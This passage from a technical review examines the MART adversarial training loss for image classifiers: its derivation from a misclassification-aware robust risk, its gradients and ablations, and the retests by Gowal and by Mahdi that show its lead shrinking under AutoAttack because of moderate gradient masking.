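The second intervention replaced PGD on one subset with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step to the edge of the ball:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇CE(x, y))

Using one attack step instead of ten made almost no difference to robust accuracy when applied to the misclassified subset, but tended to lower it when applied to the correctly classified subset. Together with the first intervention, this suggests that misclassified examples need some attack during training, but that one step is nearly as good as ten. A possible reason is that a misclassified image is already on the wrong side of the decision boundary, whereas the attack has to move a correctly classified image across it.

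The result is for a network trained on FGSM examples for 13% of its images and on PGD examples for the rest. Using one-step attacks for every image is much riskier, because training can suddenly collapse. Gui and colleagues observed this at epoch 91 of a run that used FGSM from random starting points. The network became vulnerable to PGD, and the one-step attack began to turn most misclassified training images into correctly classified ones. MART uses PGD on all images.

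### Adding a KL penalty

The third intervention kept PGD for all images and changed the loss on one subset from CE(p(x̂), y) to:

CE(p(x̂), y) + λ · KL(p(x)‖p(x̂))

Applying the penalty to the misclassified subset clearly raised robust accuracy, while applying it to the correctly classified subset raised it less. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice of loss on misclassified examples matters more than the choice of attack. MART is based on this finding. Because the penalty helped on both subsets, the experiment supports applying it more strongly to misclassified examples, but not removing it from correctly classified ones.

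Another objection to the penalty is that, on a misclassified example, it rewards the network for giving x̂ the same wrong answer as x. Altinisik and colleagues criticise TRADES and MART for this, and *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (Dong, 2023) calls such alignment between misclassified examples unnecessary or even harmful. However, cross-entropy on x̂ still trains the network towards the true label, and the penalty may mainly keep the network from distorting its decision boundary to fit a very hard point. Altinisik and colleagues also suggest that MART's penalty offsets part of the harm from attacking misclassified inputs.

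The two subsets probably also differ in ways other than whether the first network classified them correctly. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) examined training images that adversarially trained networks misclassify. Networks trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES had not learned the wrong labels of the mislabelled images identified in that study, and they tended to misclassify rare examples. If Wang and colleagues' misclassified subset contained many mislabelled images, the KL penalty could have helped there because it protected the network's predictions, which were correct even though the labels were wrong.

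A small network also misclassifies some images only because it lacks capacity. A larger network would normally misclassify fewer images, and a different mix of them, so the three effects could be larger or smaller. The instructions for the MART paper's code list training scripts for two larger networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, but none for the subset experiments, so anyone repeating those experiments has to rebuild the set-up from the paper's description.

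### A robust risk with a rule for each group

Wang and colleagues turned the third result into a formula in five steps. As before, F(x) is the class the network chooses, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

1. Start from the robust risk, averaged over n training images:

   R_rob = (1/n) Σ_i 1[F(x̂_i) ≠ y_i]

   Here x̂_i is a point in the ball that makes the bracket as large as possible.

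2. Divide the images into those with F(x_i) = y_i and those with F(x_i) ≠ y_i, using the current network. The division changes as training proceeds, unlike the fixed subsets in the experiments.

3. For a misclassified example, add a stability term that counts a change of answer under attack:

   R⁻(x) = 1[F(x̂) ≠ y] + 1[F(x) ≠ F(x̂)]

   Their reason is that lowering the first term directly may be too hard when the network cannot even classify x.

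4. For a correctly classified example, F(x) = y. Replacing F(x) with y turns the stability term into 1[y ≠ F(x̂)], which is the first term again. Only one copy is needed:

   R⁺(x) = 1[F(x̂) ≠ y]

5. Combine the two rules, using the indicator of natural misclassification as a switch:

   R_misc = (1/n) Σ_i { 1[F(x̂_i) ≠ y_i] + 1[F(x_i) ≠ F(x̂_i)] · 1[F(x_i) ≠ y_i] }

The stability term in step 4 is redundant in form, but dropping it affects the balance between the groups. If the term were included for every image, B would have a risk of 2 and C a risk of 1. With the switch, both have a risk of 1.

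Gui and colleagues sort training examples into five cases, which cover every possible outcome of this formula.

| Answer on x | Answer on x̂ | First term | Stability term after the switch | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (image A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong (image B) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | The same wrong class (image C) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Another wrong class | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

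A misclassified example always has a risk of at least 1, which can fall to zero only if the model classifies x correctly. The last row cannot occur if the attack is exact, because x is itself a misclassified point in its ball. It can occur when the attack fails, as in the collapse that Gui and colleagues observed.

With an exact attack, then, the stability term adds to R_misc only when the predicted class changes from one wrong class to another. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so R_misc equals R_rob. With more classes, R_misc can depend on which misclassified point the attack returns, since all of them, including x itself, maximise the first term equally. For A, B and C, R_misc is two thirds, the same as the robust risk.

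The formula therefore only loosely justifies a KL penalty. The penalty compares probabilities instead of final answers, so it is positive for C (0.072) even though C's stability term is zero. R_misc also applies the penalty only to misclassified examples, which the exact decomposition behind TRADES leaves out. Wang and colleagues' choice rests more on their third experiment than on the mathematics. For training, they replaced all three indicators with smooth functions, and the switch became the weight 1 − p_y(x).

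In *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the same split to certified robustness, which counts a test image only if a proof shows that no alteration in the ball can make the network misclassify it. They first tried an extreme form of stability on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, training the network to give altered versions of each misclassified image the same wrong answer it gave the original. The share of images without a proof of robustness fell sharply, but so did natural accuracy.

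They then kept the true labels and added a KL term weighted by 1 − p_y(x). Compared with the original method, which had no KL term, this raised certified robustness from 58.6% to 62.8% and lowered natural accuracy from 80.0% to 77.7%. When the KL term had the same weight for all examples, certified robustness was 60.8%. In this setting, about half of the gain therefore came from adding the KL term and the other half from giving misclassified examples extra weight.

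## 2020: the MART loss, term by term

Like the risks behind TRADES, R_misc is a count of errors and has no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each of the three indicators in R_misc with a smooth function of the network's probabilities.

| Indicator | What it counts | Smooth replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1[F(x̂) ≠ y] | A wrong answer under attack | Boosted cross-entropy on x̂ |
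| 1[F(x) ≠ F(x̂)] | A change of answer under attack | KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)) |
| 1[F(x) ≠ y] | A wrong answer before the attack | 1 − p_y(x) |

Together they give the MART loss on one training example:

boosted cross-entropy(p(x̂), y) + λ · KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)) · (1 − p_y(x))

The trade-off parameter λ is the same for every example, and training minimises the average loss. Unlike TRADES, MART has no cross-entropy term on the natural image. The natural image affects the loss only through the KL term and that term's weight.

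### Boosted cross-entropy

Boosted cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy on the adversarial example plus a second logarithm:

−log p_y(x̂) − log(1 − q)

Here q is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class on x̂. Wang and colleagues call the second part a margin term. It is zero when q is zero and grows without limit as q approaches one.

Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. With the true class listed first, the loss is 0.580 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 0.519 for (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), because the most likely wrong class has probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

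Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples make the decision boundary more complicated, so classifying them requires a stronger classifier. Mądry and colleagues had addressed the same difficulty by using larger networks. Wang and colleagues call their formula a simple boost that worked well in their experiments, and say that other boosted losses could also work.

With two classes, 1 − q is the true-class probability, so the two logarithms are equal and boosted cross-entropy is twice cross-entropy. The MART loss with λ = 6 is then twice the same loss with ordinary cross-entropy and λ = 3. With more classes, 1 − q also includes the probabilities of the other wrong classes, so boosted cross-entropy is between one and two times cross-entropy. The ratio is 1.65 for image A, 1.76 for B and 1.82 for C. Much of the boost is therefore a change of scale, which shifts the balance between the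 two parts of the loss.

### The soft weight

The weight 1 − p_y(x) falls smoothly as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. It replaces a hard switch like the one in MMA, which training cannot optimise.

This weight follows the indicator only loosely because it measures low confidence in the label, which often accompanies misclassification but can also occur without it. A misclassified example has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its weight is at least 0.5. But with ten classes, a correctly classified example can have a weight of almost 0.9, since its true-class probability only has to exceed each of the other nine. Suppose the network gives one natural image the probabilities (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and another (0.45, 0.5, 0.05), with the true class first. It classifies only the first image correctly, yet that image has the larger weight, 0.6 compared with 0.55.

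*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes MART as adding a boundary error for misclassified samples only. That description matches R_misc, but the loss used in training penalises every example whose output changes under attack, unless its true-class probability is exactly one.

The weight also applies only to the KL term, so boosted cross-entropy has the same multiplier for every example. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which proposes a weight based on distance to the decision boundary, notes this choice and reports that adding its own weight to MART's KL term made little difference.

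The soft weight is still in use. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems develop machine learning methods, includes an adversarial training loss written by the language model GPT-5.4. The loss weights each example by 0.35 + 0.65 · max(1 − p_y, σ(−margin)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight never falls below 0.35, even for examples correctly classified with high confidence, whereas MART's weight lets the penalty on those examples fall almost to zero.

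### The direction of the KL term

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) restates the loss with the natural output first, as Wang and colleagues wrote it. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which combines MART with an attack that stops early, puts the adversarial output first. If the second version denotes KL(p(x̂)‖p(x)), its penalty would be larger for B and smaller for C than in the original.

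The difference may be only in notation. Wang and colleagues released code that uses PyTorch, whose *KLDivLoss* takes the prediction first and the target second, and computes KL(target‖prediction). With the output on x̂ as the prediction and the output on x as the target, the result is KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)), although the output on x̂ comes first in the call.

### The training algorithm

A MART training step differs from plain adversarial training mainly after the attack:

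1. Take a batch of natural images with their labels.
2. For each image, start PGD from a random point in the ε-ball and take ten steps of ε/4 that raise the ordinary cross-entropy.
3. Compute the network's probabilities on both x and x̂.
4. Use them to compute the boosted cross-entropy, the KL term and the weight for each image, and average the loss over the batch.
5. Hold x̂ fixed and change the network's parameters to lower this average.

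All images get the same attack, including those the network misclassifies. The attack does not maximise the MART loss, because its objective leaves out the margin term, the KL term and the weight.

An image's weight changes throughout training. It may be 0.8 early on, when the network misclassifies the image, and 0.1 once the network has learned it.

### The loss on the three worked examples

The table shows the MART loss with λ = 6 for images A, B and C, and compares its weighted KL terms with the unweighted ones in TRADES. Both losses use the same x̂, although TRADES would generate it with a different attack.

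| | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted cross-entropy on x̂ | 0.268 | 1.609 | 4.200 |
| Weight, 1 − p_y(x) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| λ · KL, as in TRADES | 0.307 | 1.251 | 0.432 |
| λ · KL · weight, as in MART | 0.015 | 0.375 | 0.346 |
| Total MART loss | 0.283 | 1.985 | 4.545 |

The weight never exceeds one, so MART cannot increase the penalty on any example. It reduces the penalty by 20% for C, 70% for B and 95% for A. C's share of the total penalty rises from 22% to 47%, but B still has the largest penalty because its output changes most under attack.

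C, the misclassified example, supplies 67% of the total MART loss, compared with 68% in plain adversarial training and 51% in TRADES at λ = 6. On these images, MART differs from plain adversarial training mainly in the kind of loss that C receives.

### Gradients on the adversarial image

The gradient with respect to each logit gives the direction and strength of the push that a training step applies. For ordinary cross-entropy, the upward push on the true-class logit of x̂ is 1 − p_y(x̂). The derivative of the margin term adds a second part:

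(1 − p_y(x̂)) + q · p_y(x̂) / (1 − q)

The push increases from 0.15 to 0.24 for A, from 0.60 to 1.00 for B and from 0.90 to 1.47 for C. Each increase is by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, so the boost strengthens training on adversarial examples in general and hardly favours the misclassified example.

Boosted cross-entropy doubles the downward push on the logit of the strongest wrong class from q, that class's probability, to 2q. Ordinary cross-entropy also lowers the logits of all other wrong classes, but boosted cross-entropy raises them when q is above one half. For C, where q is 0.85, the third class gets an upward push of 0.23.

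*Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) derives the gradient of the KL term with the natural output held constant. The gradient with respect to the logit of class k on x̂ is then p_k(x̂) − p_k(x), so training moves each adversarial probability towards its natural value. MART multiplies this gradient by λ · (1 − p_y(x)), which at λ = 6 is 0.3 for A, 1.8 for B and 4.8 for C.

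The two parts of the loss can reach their minimums at different outputs on x̂. Boosted cross-entropy is lowest when the true class gets all the probability, and the KL term is lowest when the output on x̂ matches the output on x. The table gives the true-class probability on x̂ that minimizes each loss when the output on x is held fixed and the output on x̂ can vary freely.

| Loss | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
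|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRADES, any λ above 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| MART without the weight, λ = 6 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| MART with ordinary cross-entropy, λ = 6 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| MART, λ = 6 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

For C, the class probabilities that minimise the MART loss are (0.41, 0.49, 0.10), so the wrong class remains slightly ahead. This partly supports Dong's objection to aligning the outputs on misclassified examples. Altinisik and colleagues describe the same compromise by saying that MART in effect fills the space around a misclassified image with samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one.

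The compromise is temporary if the network learns the natural image. If its output on C improves from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the KL term pulls towards a better output, and the best true-class probability on x̂ rises from 0.41 to 0.68. An image that the network never learns, because it is too hard or mislabelled, keeps a high weight and a target close to the network's own output.

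In the table, adding the weight raises the best true-class probability by 0.08 for B but only by 0.04 for C. At a fixed λ, the weight works mainly by relaxing the penalty on correctly classified images, although MART's name suggests extra treatment for misclassified ones. Altinisik and colleagues likewise interpret the weight as reducing the impact of correctly classified examples.

### Gradients on the natural image

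MART's penalty can also change the output on x directly, through two opposing pushes.

The first comes from the KL term. A network can reduce the divergence by moving the output on x̂ towards the output on x, or the other way round. The attack has lowered the true-class probability on x̂, so moving the natural output towards the adversarial one normally lowers p_y(x) too. For the true-class logit of x, the downward push is:

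λ · p_y(x) · (1 − p_y(x)) · [log(p_y(x) / p_y(x̂)) − KL]

The second comes from the weight. If gradients pass through 1 − p_y(x), the weight contributes −λ · KL to the derivative of the loss with respect to p_y(x), so training raises the true-class probability. The corresponding contribution to the derivative with respect to the true-class logit is −λ · KL · p_y(x) · (1 − p_y(x)).

| Push on the true-class logit of x, λ = 6 | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
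|---|---|---|---|
| Downward, through the KL term | 0.017 | 0.442 | 0.596 |
| Upward, through the weight | 0.015 | 0.263 | 0.069 |
| Upward push that cross-entropy on x would give | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.800 |

For B, the weight pushes upward nearly as hard as the missing natural cross-entropy would. For C, it pushes less than a tenth as hard, because C's KL term is small. So the weight partly replaces the missing loss, but it does so least where the network most needs to learn the natural image. In all three cases, the downward push is larger than the upward push.

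Even so, natural accuracy need not fall during training. The same parameters produce the outputs on x and x̂, and the two images are very similar, so when boosted cross-entropy raises the true-class logit on x̂, it usually raises the one on x too. For C, the push on x̂ is 1.47, far stronger than either direct push on the natural output. Under MART, the network learns to classify natural images mostly by training on their adversarial versions.

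Two implementations of MART can compute the same loss value but train differently, because an implementation can block some of these gradients. If it treats only the weight as a constant, the downward push remains but the weight's upward push is gone. If it also treats the natural output in the KL term as a constant, the loss has no direct gradient through the model's output on x. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* describes the KL term with a constant natural output as simpler and more stable in practice.

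### Removing and replacing the terms

Wang and colleagues tested each term's contribution by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and λ = 6, changing one part of MART at a time. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 75 and again at epoch 90. They reported robust accuracy under PGD-20 as training curves.

Removing the weight, the KL term or both lowered robust accuracy considerably. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced robust overfitting after epoch 80.

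Removing the weight also makes the penalty stronger, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of weighting examples differently. On the three worked examples, it raises the total penalty at λ = 6 from 0.74 to 1.99. A lower λ could have compensated, but the ablation kept λ at 6. Part of the drop in robustness could therefore come from a penalty that was too strong on average, regardless of how it was distributed across examples. A better test would compare the weighted and unweighted losses, each at its own best λ.

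Replacing boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy also lowered robust accuracy throughout training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient learning. But this change, too, affects the scale of the loss as well as its form. Ordinary cross-entropy produces a smaller gradient on the true-class logit, so the KL term counts for more relative to it, much as if λ had increased. The experiment supports including the margin term at these settings, but does not show that it would still help after λ and the learning rate were adjusted.

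The network overfitted severely late in training when the boosted cross-entropy used natural images x instead of adversarial ones x̂. This version resembles TRADES, which also computes its classification loss on x and uses x̂ only in the penalty. Generating x̂ by maximising the KL term, as TRADES does, worked no better than the usual cross-entropy attack.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the weighted KL penalty to a randomly chosen 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, while every image still received boosted cross-entropy. Robust accuracy rose steadily with the proportion. They take this as confirmation that distinguishing misclassified from correctly classified examples helps. But the experiment varied only the proportion of images that received the penalty, and an unweighted KL penalty, which makes no such distinction, might produce a similar curve.

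All these comparisons also rely on PGD-20, and the choice of attack can change the result. In *MAIR*, a library of adversarial training methods, Kim, Park and colleagues list MART on ResNet-18 as 2.0 points ahead of plain adversarial training under ten-step PGD but 1.2 points behind under AutoAttack. A term that raises accuracy under PGD may therefore add no real robustness, or less than the ablations suggest.

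### Choosing the trade-off parameter

Wang and colleagues tested λ from 0.5 to 50 for both MART and TRADES. MART had higher robust accuracy under PGD-20 across the range, and its accuracy varied less. They attribute these results to MART's explicit treatment of misclassified examples.

The structure of the two losses may also explain some of MART's stability across values of λ. As λ approaches zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training on natural images, which gives almost no robustness, while MART becomes adversarial training with boosted cross-entropy, which gives robustness without any penalty. When λ is large, the weight in MART reduces its effect. On the three worked examples, MART at λ = 50 has the same total penalty as TRADES at λ = 18.5. Some of MART's stability would therefore appear even if singling out misclassified examples brought no benefit.

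The ablations used λ = 6, but the main results used λ = 5. The main CIFAR-10 experiments also used an initial learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0035 instead of 0.0002, so comparing the two sets of experiments cannot show whether 5 is better than 6. For TRADES, the main comparison used λ = 4, although Zhang and colleagues had obtained their best robust accuracy with λ = 6.

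Later work mostly adopted the higher value. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* sets λ to 6 in all its MART experiments, citing the original paper. *Robust Alignment* (2026) varied λ again and found that values of about 6 to 8 gave the best robustness for both MART and TRADES. It compared the values on robustness alone, so its results don't show which λ best balances robustness and natural accuracy. The agreement is a little surprising, because the same λ gives a much weaker penalty in MART than in TRADES.

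### Training with unlabelled images

The KL term in TRADES works without labels, but MART needs a label for its attack, its boosted cross-entropy and its weight. To train on unlabelled images, Wang and colleagues therefore first had to supply one. They followed a procedure called robust self-training (RST):

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled natural images.
2. Use its answers as labels for the unlabelled images. These are pseudo-labels.
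3. Train a new network with the MART loss on both sets.

The combined loss is:

Σ_labelled ℓ_MART + γ · Σ_unlabelled ℓ_MART

The parameter γ sets how much the pseudo-labelled images count. RST itself uses the TRADES loss in the third step. UAT++, an earlier method for unlabelled data, has a loss close to MART's, but it uses ordinary cross-entropy on adversarial examples instead of the boosted version and leaves the KL term unweighted. Wang and colleagues report that MART's robust accuracy under PGD-20 is more than two points higher than that of UAT++, with both 100,000 and 500,000 unlabelled images.

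Wrong pseudo-labels could be a particular problem for MART. Suppose the first network labels a picture of a truck as a car, and the new network correctly gives truck a probability of 0.9 and car a probability of 0.05. MART treats this correct answer as a misclassification and gives it a weight of 0.95. The high weight strengthens the KL term, which pulls the output on x̂ towards the network's correct answer, but boosted cross-entropy still pushes that output towards "car".

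## 2020: MART's reported accuracy and the retests with stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues compared MART with plain adversarial training, TRADES, MMA and a method called Dynamic, which controls how closely the training attack converges. MART had the highest robust accuracy under every attack they tried. Within a year, it had lost most of its lead in tests with stronger attacks.

### The figures in the MART paper

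The main CIFAR-10 comparison used ε = 8/255. FGSM takes a single step. CW (Carlini and Wagner) here is a version of PGD that lowers the logit margin instead of raising the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues computed the adversarial examples for the black-box column on a separately trained ResNet-50. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | PGD-20, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
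| Plain adversarial training | 84.44 | 61.89 | 47.55 | 45.98 | 80.01 |
| MMA | 84.76 | 62.08 | 48.33 | 45.77 | 80.48 |
| Dynamic | 83.33 | 62.47 | 49.40 | 46.94 | 81.38 |
| TRADES | 82.90 | 62.82 | 50.25 | 48.29 | 81.53 |
| MART | 83.07 | 65.65 | 55.57 | 54.87 | 82.70 |

On CIFAR-10, MART was 5.3 points more accurate than TRADES under PGD-20 and 6.6 points more accurate under CW. Its natural accuracy was 1.4 points lower than that of plain adversarial training. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, its lead was smaller. MART reached 96.48% under PGD-20, compared with 95.27% for Dynamic and 94.58% for TRADES. Wang and colleagues expected this, because a harder dataset probably leaves more misclassified examples during training. CIFAR-10 is also harder in other ways, so the smaller lead on MNIST is weak support for that explanation.

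They then trained a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and reported both its highest robust accuracy at any saved checkpoint ("best") and its robust accuracy at the end of training ("last"). Under the attacks in this table, every method peaked at epoch 76, just after the first cut in the learning rate.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | PGD-100, best | PGD-100, last | CW, best | CW, last |
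|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 51.55 | 49.03 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| Dynamic | 84.51 | 55.03 | 51.70 | 54.12 | 50.07 | 51.34 | 49.27 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 55.68 | 51.27 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 57.88 | 55.04 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

The paper highlights the last checkpoints, where MART was 8 points ahead of plain adversarial training and 4 points ahead of TRADES under PGD-20. At the best checkpoints, the leads were 5.9 and 2.2 points. About half of the 4-point lead over TRADES therefore came from reduced robust overfitting, which early stopping also prevents. Rice and colleagues had already reached 57.7% under PGD-20 with plain adversarial training and early stopping, less than a point below MART's best figure.

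The larger network also helped MART less than it helped the other methods. MART's best accuracy under CW was 54.58%, slightly below the 54.87% in the main comparison. TRADES gained 3.7 points and plain adversarial training gained 4.8.

Adding unlabelled images raised all the figures. With 500,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10, MART scored 65.04% under PGD-20, against 63.10% for RST, the self-training method that uses the TRADES loss. MART's natural accuracy was lower, at 86.30% against 89.70%. With 100,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-34-8, MART scored 61.88% and RST 59.60%, and MART's natural accuracy was 1.6 points lower. RST's higher natural accuracy could come from a different balance between its two loss terms, so these results don't show which loss is better overall.

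Wang and colleagues gave three reasons to believe that gradient masking did not explain MART's results:

- PGD-20 lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, so extra steps made the attack stronger.
- White-box attacks lowered accuracy more than black-box ones.
- SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, did not lower accuracy further than PGD.

### The DeepMind retest

In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind published a study of adversarial training based on more than 150 robust networks. They varied the loss, the training attack, the amount of data, the network's size and several other details, usually one at a time from a common set-up.

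To compare losses, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with ten-step PGD. Without extra data, training lasted 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters. With extra data, half of each batch came from 500,000 pseudo-labelled images. They trained two networks per setting and used accuracy on 1,024 held-out images under 40-step PGD both to stop training early and to choose the better network.

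The final test ran three attacks in sequence on all 10,000 test images:

1. AutoAttack's APGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps and five restarts.
2. APGD on the difference of logits ratio, also with 100 steps and five restarts.
3. MultiTargeted, which attacks the margin to each wrong class separately, with 200 steps and ten restarts.

On two published networks, this sequence gave robust accuracies within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

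| Method | Natural, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Natural, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

Without extra data, MART and TRADES were within 0.02 points of each other in robust accuracy, and both were about 1.1 points above plain adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues repeated the plain training ten times and found a spread of ±0.23 points, so the gain over it is probably real, but the difference between MART and TRADES is too small to be meaningful. MART had the lowest natural accuracy of the three, 4.3 points below plain adversarial training.

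Other changes gave similar robustness with less loss of natural accuracy. Plain adversarial training with ε enlarged by 20% during training reached 51.81% robust accuracy, almost the same as MART, and its natural accuracy was 3.1 points higher. Weight averaging, in which the network is tested with a running average of its parameters instead of their final values, raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by 1.41 points.

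With extra data, MART came last. It was 1.2 points behind TRADES, a clear difference, and 0.16 points behind plain adversarial training, which is within the ±0.25 spread of repeated runs. MART's lead over RST, which Wang and colleagues had measured with the same amount of extra data, did not reappear.

Gowal and colleagues also report an extreme case, in which a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, trained with MART and extra data, had an accuracy of 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under their three attacks. The best network in their study had the same architecture but used TRADES, weight averaging and a different activation function. Its accuracy was 67.16% under 40-step PGD and 65.87% under the stronger attacks. The MART network was therefore about four points ahead under PGD but about five points behind under the stronger attacks.

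### Separating the attack from the training set-up

The DeepMind study changed the training as well as the attack. Its initial learning rate was ten times as high as in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, and its weight decay was a seventh as large. Some of MART's lead may have depended on those settings. Isolating the effect of the attack requires testing the same networks with several attacks.

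Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) did this in *MemLoss* with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained every method for 70 epochs and used λ = 5 for both TRADES and MART.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 84.16 | 82.85 | 79.86 |
| PGD, 40 steps, five restarts | 48.17 | 51.72 | 52.71 |
| CW, 40 steps | 48.36 | 49.90 | 48.84 |
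| AutoAttack | 45.83 | 48.84 | 47.22 |

MART was a point more accurate than TRADES under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, but 1.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 5.5 points for MART, 2.9 for TRADES and 2.3 for plain adversarial training.

The CW row conflicts with the original paper, where MART led TRADES by 6.6 points under a similar attack. The choice of attack cannot explain that difference, so the training settings probably matter too. Testing the networks from the original main comparison with AutoAttack would show how much of the lead came from the attack and how much from the training settings, but nobody seems to have done this.

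Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, MART was 0.8 points more robust than TRADES, but its natural accuracy was 4.1 points lower. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 4.8 points less robust than TRADES. MART was ahead of plain adversarial training on all three datasets, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. But Kim and colleagues' library of training methods lists MART 1.2 points behind plain adversarial training on the same type of network. Whether MART improves on plain adversarial training seems to depend on the set-up.

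These retests may be slightly unfair to MART because both Gowal and colleagues and Mahdi and colleagues kept whichever checkpoint of each network did best under PGD. If a loss is prone to gradient masking, this rule can favour a checkpoint where PGD works badly over a more robust one. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend stronger attacks for early stopping as well as for the final test.

Mahdi and colleagues kept the idea behind MART's weight in their own loss, which adds a second KL term to TRADES. This term is computed on the adversarial example from the previous epoch and multiplied by one minus the true-class probability on that example. Training with this loss gave 49.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point more than TRADES alone. That gain combines the effects of the weight and of reusing old adversarial examples.

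### Why the original checks missed the problem

The checks that Wang and colleagues ran can detect severe gradient masking, in which gradients are useless to an attacker. MART's masking is milder, and Gowal and colleagues call it moderate. All three attacks in their final test follow gradients, so the gradients of MART networks do lead to adversarial examples, though PGD-20 on the cross-entropy misses many of them.

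Comparing FGSM with PGD-20 cannot detect this. In the main table, the extra steps lowered MART's accuracy from 65.65% to 55.57%, which shows that the gradients carried useful information, but 20 steps may not have been enough, and cross-entropy may not have been the best loss for the attack to maximize. Even 100 steps lowered the best WideResNet-34-10 figure by only 0.7 points, so running PGD for longer would have revealed little.

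The black-box comparison was even easier to pass. MART classified 83.07% of natural images and 82.70% of the transferred adversarial examples correctly, so the black-box attack barely lowered its accuracy. Any moderately effective white-box attack will lower it more. The WideResNet-70-16 whose accuracy fell from 71.08% to 60.63% would have passed this check with any black-box accuracy above 71.08%.

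SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly altered copies of an image. The estimate is noisy, so SPSA is normally weaker than PGD on a network with usable gradients. SPSA did not beat PGD here, but that would be expected whether the network had no gradient masking or a moderate amount.

The CW attack came closest to a real test because it uses a different loss. But MART kept its lead over TRADES under CW in the original experiments, so this test revealed no problem. Unlike CW, the later attacks use many restarts, set their step sizes automatically and target each wrong class separately. Networks in other papers can likewise show none of the usual warning signs and still lose ten points of accuracy under a better attack.

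### Margin losses in the training attack

Gowal and colleagues found a possible clue to the cause when they changed the loss that the training attack maximises. One option was the margin loss, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. They tested each network with 40-step PGD on this same margin loss and then with their stronger attacks. These are the results without extra data:

| Training method | Loss maximised by the training attack | PGD-40 on the margin loss | Stronger attacks | Drop |
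|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Cross-entropy | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | Margin loss | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.9 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.9 |
| TRADES | Margin loss | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.2 |

Training against the margin attack made both methods look more robust under the weaker test but lowered their accuracy under the stronger one. For plain adversarial training, the apparent gain was 0.9 points and the actual drop was 2.0. With extra data, the drop grew to 6.4 points. Gowal and colleagues interpreted this as gradient masking. The networks' adaptation to the attack they trained against may explain part of the gap, since the weaker test used the same loss.

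MART's boosted cross-entropy also contains a margin term, which Wang and colleagues compared to the loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The experiment does not show that this term causes MART's masking, because MART's training attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy and the margin term appears only in the loss that the network then minimises. The two terms also differ in form, since the margin loss uses logits and MART's term uses a probability.

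MART also differs from plain adversarial training in its KL term and example weights, and either could contribute to the masking. Li and colleagues later found masking in TRADES, which has no margin term, mainly when λ was low, and MART's weights also shrink the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues' experiment without the margin term cannot show whether that term causes the masking, because it relied on PGD-20, and masking inflates accuracy under that attack. A direct test would train MART with and without the margin term and compare how far each model's accuracy falls from PGD-20 to AutoAttack.

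### MART on the AutoAttack leaderboard

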